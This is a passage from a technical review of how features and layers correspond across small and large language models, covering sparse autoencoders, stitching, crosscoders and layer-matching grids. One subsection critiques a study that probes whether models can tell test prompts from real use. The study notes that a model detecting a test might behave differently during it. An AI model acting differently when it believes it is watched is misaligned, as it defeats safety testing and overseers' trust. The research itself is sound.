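Every group scores well above its shuffled baseline, so the agreement isn't limited to broad differences such as verbs against nouns. But the groups are less abstract than their names suggest. Among the 24 emotion features in Pythia-70M, the most common words were "free" and "pain", with four features each, and "free" often has nothing to do with emotion. Many of these features may only detect a word, in which case they could match because the two models have similar token embeddings, even if the models process emotions differently.

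### What the filters leave out

Lan and colleagues' high scores apply only to the pairs they kept, typically about 20%. For example, of the 32,768 features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, 8,170 still had a partner in layer 5 of Pythia-160M after the token filter, and 4,796 (15%) remained after they removed features that shared a partner.

Features that respond to the same words tend to have similar relative positions in both models. The selection doesn't make this result circular, because the filters use the tokens on which features are active, not the decoder vectors. Shuffling the selected features also reduces the score almost to zero.

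The filters limit what the scores show. The team added the punctuation filter after noticing that pairs of features active on punctuation greatly reduced the scores. They suggest that a feature active on an exclamation mark may represent the words before it, such as a name in one sentence and food in another, so matching these features by activity alone works badly. If that is right, the filter removes bad pairs, but it may also remove features that summarise context, which are among the more interesting ones to compare. Another filter, which prevents several features from having the same partner, raised SVCCA between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M from 0.03 to 0.35.

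The 20% estimate also doesn't measure how many features recur, because the filters exclude genuine matches on commas but can keep pairs with a correlation of just 0.1. The share kept also depends heavily on the dictionaries. For the same language models, only 2 to 4% of pairs survived with SAEs the team trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 20 to 30% with published SAEs trained on about 8 billion.

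Two of the team's own SAEs for Pythia-70M, trained from different seeds, had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers. For L1 SAEs on a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the score between seeds was 0.94. The ceiling set by comparing SAEs of the same model therefore ranges from below 0.4 to above 0.9, depending on the model and the SAEs. No such figure is available for the Gemma SAEs, so a score of 0.70 between the 2B and 9B models could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

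Lan and colleagues also compared Pythia-70M with a copy in which they had randomised all weights except the token embeddings. The SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, which suggests that token embeddings and the statistics of text aren't enough to produce the agreement between trained models. But this control used the weaker SAEs, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. Comparing randomised copies of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M with each other, rather than a trained network with a random one, would show more directly how much agreement arises without training.

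Using the same dictionary size for both models can also distort the comparison. The Gemma dictionaries have 7.1 features per dimension for the 2B model but only 4.6 for the 9B. If the larger model represents more features, its dictionary will miss more of them, and the two models will look more alike than they are.

### Moving a dictionary from a small model to a large one

Instead of training a dictionary on each model and searching for matches, Chen and colleagues moved a small model's SAE to a larger model. They used the affine stitch between the two to map the large model's activations down, applied the SAE, and mapped its reconstruction back up. These steps combine into a single new SAE. If W_e and b_e are the encoder's matrix and constant, and W_d and b_d are the decoder's, the moved versions are

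W_e′ = P↓W_e,  b_e′ = b↓W_e + b_e,
W_d′ = W_dP↑,  b_d′ = b_dP↑ + b↑.

The downward map changes how the SAE detects a feature, and the upward map changes the direction the SAE writes for it. Each feature in the new SAE corresponds to one in the original, so no matching is necessary. But the new SAE, like the stitch, can use only as many dimensions as the small model has.

The table compares the original SAEs on the small models with the moved versions on the large models. Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct. The last three columns show how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's activations, or when the replacement comes from mapping the large model's activations to the small model's space and back without an SAE.

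| Models | Unexplained variance, original SAE | Unexplained variance, moved SAE | Loss added, original SAE | Loss added, mapping down and up | Loss added, moved SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

For Gemma, the SAE leaves 21% of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and 42% after it is moved to the 9B model. The added loss is 0.85, close to the 0.80 obtained by summing the SAE's original added loss and the loss from the mapping. Losses don't have to add up this way, but the result suggests that moving the dictionary adds little loss beyond these two sources.

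The moved SAE does far worse than the two separate effects would suggest, at 0.96 against 0.12 in GPT-2 and 2.16 against 0.51 in Pythia. The GPT-2 result is more informative because the mapping alone does almost no harm there, yet the small model's dictionary describes the mapped activations poorly. The large model may combine or use features in ways that the small model doesn't, or the map may distort activations in a way that the upward map can undo but the SAE can't handle.

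A moved SAE is also a useful starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, starting either from random weights or from an SAE moved up from Pythia-70M. The SAE that started from the moved weights reached about 90% of variance explained with 30 to 50% less computation. This figure includes the computation for the stitch, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. The moved features also rotated less during training than randomly initialised ones did.

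The time saved shows only that features moved from the small model start closer to useful directions than random vectors do. Vectors taken from the large model's own activations might also save time. Without that comparison, the saving can't show how many features the two sizes share.

### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues also examined which features transfer. They drew sentences from a text collection and had a language model write five variants of each, with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active somewhere in each of the six sentences, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise.

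For each feature, they multiplied its activity on a token by how strongly it favours the token that follows, then correlated this product between the original feature in the small model and the moved feature in the large one. A high correlation means the two features are active on the same tokens and push predictions the same way.

In GPT-2, structural features transferred consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very poorly. Pythia and Gemma showed a somewhat similar pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the basic machinery of language stays much the same as models grow, and that larger models may use most of their new dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

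The experiment supports only part of this explanation. It starts from the small model's features, so it can't detect features that only the large model has. Structural features are also active more often, so training the map on squared error favours them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A rare semantic feature, like the steering vector for Czech, could therefore transfer badly even if the large model has an exact counterpart. The categories are rough too, because a feature for the word "But" counts as structural if the variants keep that word.

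A few structural features with known roles seem to keep those roles when transferred to a larger model. Two features in the smallest GPT-2 write strongly to directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, a pattern researchers associate with adjusting the model's confidence. They did the same after transfer to GPT-2 medium. Another feature controls how much an attention head draws on the first token. After transfer, it had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another, so a transferred feature can also gain new effects.

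### Features that appear as models grow

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, asked which features of the largest Pythia model are also active in smaller ones. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects through Pythia-12B and trained an SAE on the activations at each question's last token. The dictionary was very small, with 512 features and only one active per question. A language model wrote a label for each feature, such as "Economic Growth Factors", then used the label to predict whether the feature would be active on ten further questions. The team kept only features with at most one wrong prediction.

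Sawmya and colleagues then rotated the activations of nine smaller Pythia models into the 12B model's space, matching its activations as closely as possible. Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the features. Pythia-410M activated about 95%, and the share stayed high in all larger models. They suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to represent these subjects.

The jump of more than 90 percentage points between two neighbouring sizes could be a gradual change that the method makes look sudden. Exactly one feature is active for every question, so a question can't activate both "physics" and "mathematics", even weakly. If a small model's rotated activations all lean towards one feature, that feature can be the active one for nearly every question, and the others will appear to be absent. A modest shift in the activations could then make hundreds of features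 appear at once.

Other results from the study fit this explanation. After rotation, even the smallest model had a CKA above 0.90 with the 12B model, so overall geometry didn't change as abruptly as the share of active features. During the 12B model's own training, that share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. It seems unlikely that the model lost a third of its academic concepts and then recovered them. A measure of how well the angles between questions matched also rose sharply at Pythia-410M, so the representations may really change around that size, but the percentages probably exaggerate the change.

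The result also doesn't show that Pythia-160M has few features of its own. Lan and colleagues found thousands of feature pairs between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, mostly for words and simple topics. The dictionary from the 12B model represents only broad subjects found in exam questions, and a small model may well represent the words in a question without summarising its subject at the last token. One could test whether Pythia-160M groups the questions differently by training another SAE on its activations for the same questions and comparing the two sets of labels.

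### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for two models together. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. For models A and B, it reads both activation vectors to decide how active each feature is, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder:

f = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b),
ĥ_A = D_A f + c_A,  ĥ_B = D_B f + c_B.

Each feature has one activity level but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If both vectors are long, the feature counts as shared. If one is close to zero, the feature seems to belong only to the other model. The two models can have different widths, so the method suits comparisons across sizes.

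Training a crosscoder jointly on two models can overstate how many features they share. For example, a large model may distinguish Czech from Slovak while a small one has only a single direction for both. The crosscoder can learn a Czech feature from the large model's activations, and that feature will also get a decoder vector in the small model, because the small model's activations change when the text is Czech. The same happens for Slovak. Both features then look shared, although the small model doesn't distinguish the two languages. One could check for this by testing whether the two decoder vectors in the small model point in the same direction, or by computing each feature's activity from the small model alone.

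The dictionary's limited size adds to this bias. A shared entry can reduce reconstruction error in both models, while an entry for one model can reduce it only in that model. Training may therefore use the dictionary's capacity on shared features and leave out rarer ones found in only one model.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake. Many versions use a penalty on each feature's activity multiplied by the lengths of its decoder vectors. For a feature active at strength 1 that should contribute an amount s to the small model's activations, training chooses the length x that minimises

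(s − x)² + λx,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. A feature that is faint in the small model but strong in the large one will therefore seem to exist only in the large one. On the superposition account, rare features should be faint in small models, so this error would make interference look like missing features.

Dominant activations affect crosscoders too. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. Only 3 to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred across seeds, but removing the dominant component from both inputs raised the share to 83 to 93%. All four pairs came from one model, so the experiment doesn't compare sizes. Still, it means a crosscoder between two Pythia sizes should be trained from several seeds, with the dominant component removed, before anyone interprets its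 top features.

### Whether a small model's features are a subset

The evidence shows that small and large models share many features, but it does not show that the small model's features are a subset of the large model's, as the quantization model predicts they are. Structural features transfer consistently from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M activates a high share of Pythia-12B's broad subjects, both of which fit this prediction. The semantic features that fail to transfer would count against it if the large model lacks them, but the failure may instead come from the map between the two models.

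The number of features isn't a reliable guide either. If larger models split general features into more specific ones, each feature in Pythia-70M should correspond to several in Pythia-160M. In one respect, Lan and colleagues found the opposite. In the layer pair with 8,170 matches, about 41% dropped out because several of the small model's features had the same partner in the larger one. But a dictionary of 32,768 features gives Pythia-70M 64 features per dimension and Pythia-160M only 43, so the SAE may have divided the smaller model's features more finely. The matching method also produces shared partners, because pairing every feature with its best available partner sends poor matches to the same few features.

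A fairer test would measure matches in both directions and divide each rate by the ceiling for the model where the features come from:

ρ(A→B) = m(A→B) / m(A→A′).

m(A→B) is the share of features in A's dictionary that have a match in B's, and A′ is a second dictionary for model A, trained from another seed. All the match rates should use correlations between feature activations, since decoder vectors of different widths can't be compared directly. The dictionaries would also need to be trained in the same way and tested at several sizes.

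Suppose 40% of the small model's features have a match in the large model and 50% have one in a second dictionary for the small model. Dividing the first share by the second gives a corrected rate of 0.8. If 30% of the large model's features have a match in the small model and 60% have one in a second dictionary for the large model, the corrected rate in that direction is 0.5. These rates would suggest that most of the small model's reproducible features recur in the large one, while half of the large model's reproducible features are new or too faint for the small model's dictionary to find. Two rates near 1 would fit the superposition account better, and two low rates would mean that each size has many features of its own. None of the studies above reports all four shares needed for this test.

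## Whether a small model matches the early layers or the whole of a larger one

Match rates between dictionaries can show how much two model sizes have in common, but not which of their layers correspond. To find that out, researchers compare every layer of the small model with every layer of the large one and look for the best matches. In most of these comparisons, the best-matching layers are at roughly equal relative depth, which suggests that a small model performs the larger model's whole computation in fewer steps. However, the comparisons cover few pairs of models, and some properties of the layers don't follow this pattern.

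### What each answer predicts

In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5B model has 28 layers and the 14B model has 48. A grid can show how their layers compare, with a column for each layer of the small model, a row for each layer of the large one, and darker cells for better matches. If the small model matches the first 28 layers of the large one, the dark cells form a line that rises one row per column and ends at row 28, so the top 20 rows have no match. If the small model does the large model's whole computation in fewer layers, the line rises about 1.7 rows per column and goes from one corner of the grid to the opposite one.

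| Layer of the 1.5B model | Match in the 14B model if the small model equals its first layers | Match in the 14B model if the small model takes fewer steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 14 | 14 | 24 |
| 21 | 21 | 36 |
| 28 | 28 | 48 |

The third account is that the small model has fewer features. If so, even the darkest cells should be imperfect matches, because the small model lacks some of what the large model represents at the same stage. This account is compatible with either of the other two because it does not predict where the line runs.

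### A linear map for every pair of layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, made such a grid for these two Qwen models. They wanted to know whether deeper models use their additional layers for new kinds of computation. For each layer m of the 1.5B model and each layer l of the 14B model, they trained a separate linear map f to predict the large model's activations from the small model's. This took more than 1,300 maps and the equivalent of 80 days on one graphics card. They measured the relative error of each map,

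e(l, m) = ‖h_l − f(h_m)‖ / ‖h_l‖,

where h_l is the large model's activation vector and h_m the small model's. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting zero everywhere.

Csordás and colleagues found that the best matches between the small model and the 14B model were between layers at the same relative depth. They reasoned that if the 14B model did something new in its additional layers, those layers would be hard to predict, and only about as many layers would be predictable as the small model has. They conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one, which does the same kind of computation in smaller steps.

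The locations of the best matches are more informative than the sizes of the errors. All the errors for one layer of the 14B model have the same target, so comparing them fairly shows which layer of the 1.5B model predicts it best. Errors for different 14B layers are harder to compare, because some layers are easier to predict for uninteresting reasons, such as a large component shared by all tokens. The 1.5B model is also narrower. Activations mapped from its 1,536 dimensions can vary in at most 30% of the 14B model's 5,120, so a high error could come from this limit as well as from missing features.

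The corners of the grid are weak evidence too. The first layers should match because both models read the same tokens, and the last layers should match because both models have to predict the same next token. Even if the 1.5B model copied the 14B model's first 24 layers and used its own last four to turn the result into a prediction, the grid would still have good matches in both corners. The middle layers are better evidence. Layer 14 of the small model should match layer 14 of the larger one if the small model matches only the early layers, and layer 24 if it matches the whole model. The diagonal in the grid favours layer 24.

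Neighbouring layers are so alike that the line of matching layers must be blurred. The same team found that the residual streams at neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B often had a cosine similarity close to 1. A layer of the small model may therefore predict several neighbouring layers of the large one almost equally well, just as the large blocks in Pythia's CKA maps hid which individual layers corresponded. A straight line is then hard to tell from a slightly bent one, but a gap of ten layers should still be visible.

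An untrained pair of models would be a useful control, because layers at equal relative depth might take in similar amounts of context even without training, and this could produce a faint diagonal. Csordás and colleagues compared only one pair of models because of the cost, and they recommend repeating the experiment with other models, including deeper ones.

### A change halfway through the layers

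Other experiments by Csordás and colleagues support the same conclusion without a learned map. They measured the size of what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream, relative to the length of the vector already there. This ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the model and stayed low until the last few layers. At about the point where the ratio dropped, the layers switched from mostly cancelling parts of the existing vector to mostly strengthening it.

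The drop also came near the middle in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The three models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so the drop came at around layers 16, 40 and 63. If the 8B model matched the first layers of the 405B model, the drop should come at about the same layer number in both.

To find out what the second half of the layers does, the team skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a late layer changed the model's prediction for the current token but had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. The late layers therefore seem mainly to refine the next prediction, and the larger models use more layers to do this.

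Harder problems didn't make the models rely more on late layers either. The team compared mathematics problems of different difficulty, and questions that require combining different numbers of facts. In both cases, the layers that mattered most for later tokens stayed at about the same depth. This fits the idea that additional layers don't add longer chains of reasoning within a single pass through the model. However, with only 20 examples per level, the team could have missed a small shift.

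Qwen3's 8B and 14B models behaved much like the Llama models, but its 32B model differed. In the 32B model, layers before about layer 40 of 64 barely built on what earlier layers had computed for previous tokens. The model also made substantial use of its late layers. If these results hold on more text, the 32B model doesn't simply spread the 14B model's computation over more layers. Most of these measurements used ten grade-school mathematics problems, so the difference may not appear on ordinary text.

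### Layer matches as relative depths

Layer pairs that researchers found for other purposes provide a separate check. The table lists the pairs that Chen and colleagues stitched together and one high-scoring pair from the dictionary comparison by Lan and colleagues. It also gives each layer's relative depth, in brackets, and the match that each account predicts.

| Models | Basis of the match | Layer in the small model | Matching layer in the large model | Predicted if first layers match | Predicted at equal relative depth |
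|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | SVCCA | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 4 of 12 (0.33) | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | SVCCA | 6 of 12 (0.50) | 10 of 24 (0.42) | 6 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | SVCCA | 20 of 26 (0.77) | 33 of 42 (0.79) | 20 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Sparse features | 11 of 26 (0.42) | 21 of 42 (0.50) | 11 | 18 |

In GPT-2 and Gemma, the matching layer is closer to the one at equal relative depth than to the one predicted if the small model matches the larger model's first layers. In the Pythia pair, the match is one layer away from the first-layers prediction and two layers away from the equal-depth prediction. But when Lan and colleagues compared the same two Pythia models, the middle layers matched best. These are the third and fourth layers of the 6-layer model and roughly the fifth to eighth of the 12-layer model, so this result favours equal relative depth.

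The disagreement over Pythia may not mean much, because moving by one layer in a six-layer model changes the relative depth by 0.17. The numbering also matters, since researchers often count layers from zero. If Lan and colleagues did, their Gemma pair is the 12th of 26 layers and the 22nd of 42, with relative depths of 0.46 and 0.52.

Balogh and Jelasity found that matching layers is also unreliable between image transformers of identical design. A difference of one or two layers between models of different sizes could therefore come from differences between their training runs. The Gemma match at layer 33 is stronger evidence, because it is 13 layers from where it would be if the small model matched only the first layers of the larger one.

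### A signal that moves with size

If a large model is a stretched version of a small one, a given property of the text should be easiest to read from the activations at the same relative depth in both. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found that this depth changes with scale for one property, whether the text comes from a test or from real use. This property matters for safety testing because a model that detects a test might behave differently during it.

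Manek used 203 pairs of prompts, each with one answer labelled as a test and one labelled as real use. At each layer, he averaged the activations on the answer token for each label and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. He then scored each of 400 other texts by how far its tokens extended along this direction on average, and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of text. AUROC is the probability that a random text of one kind scores higher than a random text of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows the relative depth at which each model separated the texts best.

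| Model | Relative depth of the best layer | AUROC at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.694 |

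In Qwen, the best layer moves from the end of the 1.5B and 3B models to the very beginning of the 14B and 32B models. This doesn't fit the first-layers account either, since the best layer would then keep the same number. Gemma's best layer also moves earlier in its largest model. Llama's two models fit the stretched account fairly well. Their best layers are layer 6 of 16 and layer 12 of 28, and equal relative depth would put the larger model's best layer at 10 or 11.

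The Qwen results don't support Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from early layers. By his definitions, the best layer of the 14B model is the first of 48. He recorded activations before each layer's attention, so an activation at the first layer is just the embedding of a single token and contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. The direction can therefore only reflect the difference between answer tokens such as "A" and "B", and the AUROC of 0.754 must come from differences in which words the two kinds of text contain. In the 32B model, the best layer is the second of 64, where activations have passed through only one layer.

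The result for Gemma 2 27B is weak for a different reason. With 400 texts, chance alone would typically move one layer's AUROC about 0.03 away from 0.5. The best of the model's 46 layers reached only 0.586, so that layer's exact position means little.

A small change in the scores can also move the best layer a long way. If a model separates the texts almost equally well near its beginning and near its end, a difference of 0.01 in AUROC can decide which end has the best layer. Plots of AUROC against relative depth would therefore test the stretched account better than the best layer alone. Even if the property does move, that is consistent with a diagonal in the Qwen grid, because the probe follows a single direction while the maps have to predict the whole activation vector.

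### Geometry organised for prediction

Layers at equal relative depth can also differ in how their geometry relates to the model's predictions. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, compared seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, and three models from other families. For each layer, he tested whether the distances between inputs fit the directions that the output matrix uses to score tokens better than they fit random sets of directions. In the intermediate layers, the fit was much better than random, peaking at 9 to 24 standard deviations above random.

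In models with a width of up to 1,024 (the 70M, 160M and 410M models in Pythia), the late layers gradually lost this organisation during training, while in models with a width of 2,048 or more they kept it. If the large models were only stretched versions of the small ones, the late layers of both should have the same kind of geometry.

Pythia's design helps narrow down the cause. The 410M and 1.4B models are on opposite sides of the divide but both have 24 layers, so depth can't explain why they differ. The 410M and 1.0B models are also on opposite sides, and Biderman and colleagues trained them with the same peak learning rate, so learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Width remains a plausible cause, but the wider models also have more parameters and predict text better. Other training settings might matter in other families. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in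 Language Models* (2026) reports that settings such as batch size affect how many dimensions the output matrix effectively uses.

Xu says the small models lose the organisation while their loss keeps improving. This fits Pythia-410M better than the two smallest models. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that training loss was lowest at around step 50,000 of 143,000 for Pythia-70M and around step 76,000 for Pythia-160M. The 410M model's loss was still falling slightly near the end. In the two smallest models, part of the change in geometry may therefore be part of a general decline late in training.

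The small models also seem to keep the underlying structure. Xu traced the change to a few dominant directions that move away from those the output matrix uses, and found that removing those dominant directions restored the fit. A similarity score such as CKA could therefore show a large difference between the late layers of Pythia-410M and 1.4B even if most of what they represent is similar.

Measures of a representation's overall shape can miss this difference. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked how many directions the representations effectively use and how quickly variance falls from one principal component to the next. They found the same sequence of three phases during training in OLMo models from 1B to 7B and in Pythia models from 160M to 12B, a range that spans Xu's divide.

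Another paper by Xu, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), shows how distances can mislead. He changed a model's final activations along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. This moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The result held in all ten models he tested, including Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. It occurs because the most likely next tokens differ from one another largely along these directions. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a small change can decide between "cup" and "glass".

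This is a problem for the Qwen grid because its errors are also distances. Xu tested only the final activations, so it isn't clear whether the same applies in the middle layers, where the grid is most informative. Measuring how much each mapped activation raises the large model's loss would show whether the best matches also preserve what that model needs to make its predictions.

### Compression and context

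Comparing models of equal depth lets researchers study differences in features without differences in the number of processing steps. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers with widths of 64, 128 and 256, with ten models of each width trained from different seeds. All had a two-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder, and they translated sentences into formal representations of their meaning, such as database queries.

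To measure how compressed a representation is, they divided the range of each dimension into N bins of equal width and counted how many token representations fell into each. They then computed the average entropy per dimension,

H = −(1/d) Σⱼ Σ_b p_jb log p_jb,

where d is the width and p_jb is the share of representations in bin b of dimension j. The entropy is highest when the representations spread evenly over all the bins and zero when they all fall into one. Lower entropy means more compression.

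The larger models compressed their representations more in each dimension, which doesn't necessarily mean that they represent less. Conklin and Smith compare this to Morse code, which needs several dots and dashes for most letters but has only two symbols to tell apart. A wide model can likewise spread information over more dimensions and use fewer distinct levels in each. Five binary digits can distinguish 26 letters, while a single digit would need 26 levels. Conklin and Smith suggest that this makes larger models' representations more robust to noise.

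Extreme activations could distort this measure in large language models. If most values in a dimension lie between −1 and 1 but one token reaches 100, ten equal bins would each be about 10 wide, and nearly all the values would fall into one bin. The dimension would look highly compressed even though it still separates ordinary tokens. Other measures of compression may not change with model size in the same way. For Llama and Qwen models, *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that the effective number of dimensions depends on model size, but the share of variance on the first principal component hardly does.

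Conklin and Smith also found that larger models separated the representations of individual tokens and parts of speech less well than small ones, but separated those of pairs of neighbouring words better. For example, a larger model would tend to distinguish "fine" in "fine print" from "fine" in "fine weather" more clearly, but its representations of "fine" would overlap more with those of other words. The larger models also performed better on both tasks.

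Better separation of word pairs may help a model generalise. Among ten runs of the medium-sized model on one task, those that separated word pairs better also did better on unfamiliar combinations of words, with a correlation of 0.65. The sample is small, but all ten runs used the same width, so differences in model size don't explain the correlation.

These results suggest that a larger model's additional features may include finer distinctions of context. A small model might have one feature for "fine" where a large model has several, each for a different use of the word. But the largest of these transformers is only half as wide as Pythia-70M, and they learned a narrow task instead of predicting general text. The results show that width can change what a model distinguishes at a fixed depth, but they don't show that it does so in the same way in large language models.

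### Fewer steps or fewer features

A small model can be coarser than a large one because each layer makes a larger change or because each layer represents fewer features. Most of the evidence from layer matching concerns the first possibility. The diagonal in the Qwen grid, the change halfway through the Llama models and most of the matches in GPT-2 and Gemma all suggest that small models take larger steps through a similar computation. Middle layers turn the residual stream by smaller angles in deeper Pythia models, which is consistent with this. None of these results shows whether the small model has all the features of the large one, because removing half the features from every layer could leave the same layers matching best.

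The transformers that differ in width but not in depth are more direct evidence about features. The geometry of Pythia's late layers probably also depends on width, but it is weaker evidence for missing features because removing a few directions restores the fit with the output matrix. The shift in which layers separate tests from real use isn't clear evidence about either steps or features, because the layers that separate them best in the largest Qwen models mostly reflect vocabulary.

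One of the earlier stitching results suggests that more layers can't fully make up for a lack of features. The GPT-2 hybrid had 20 layers but predicted text no better than the 12-layer small model, although the stitch itself may have lost some information.

Two pairs of Pythia models could separate the effects of width and depth more cleanly. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers, so both accounts of depth predict the same match for every layer. If corresponding layers still differed more than they do between two seeds of the same model, the number of layers couldn't explain the difference. The 1.0B and 1.4B models have 16 and 24 layers but the same width, so a difference in width can't limit a linear map between them. Layer 8 of the 1.0B model should match layer 8 of the 1.4B model if the smaller model matches the first layers of the larger one, and layer 12 if it does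 the whole computation in fewer steps. Mapping every layer of one model to every layer of the other would take 384 maps, with about 15% as many parameters in total as the maps between the two Qwen models.
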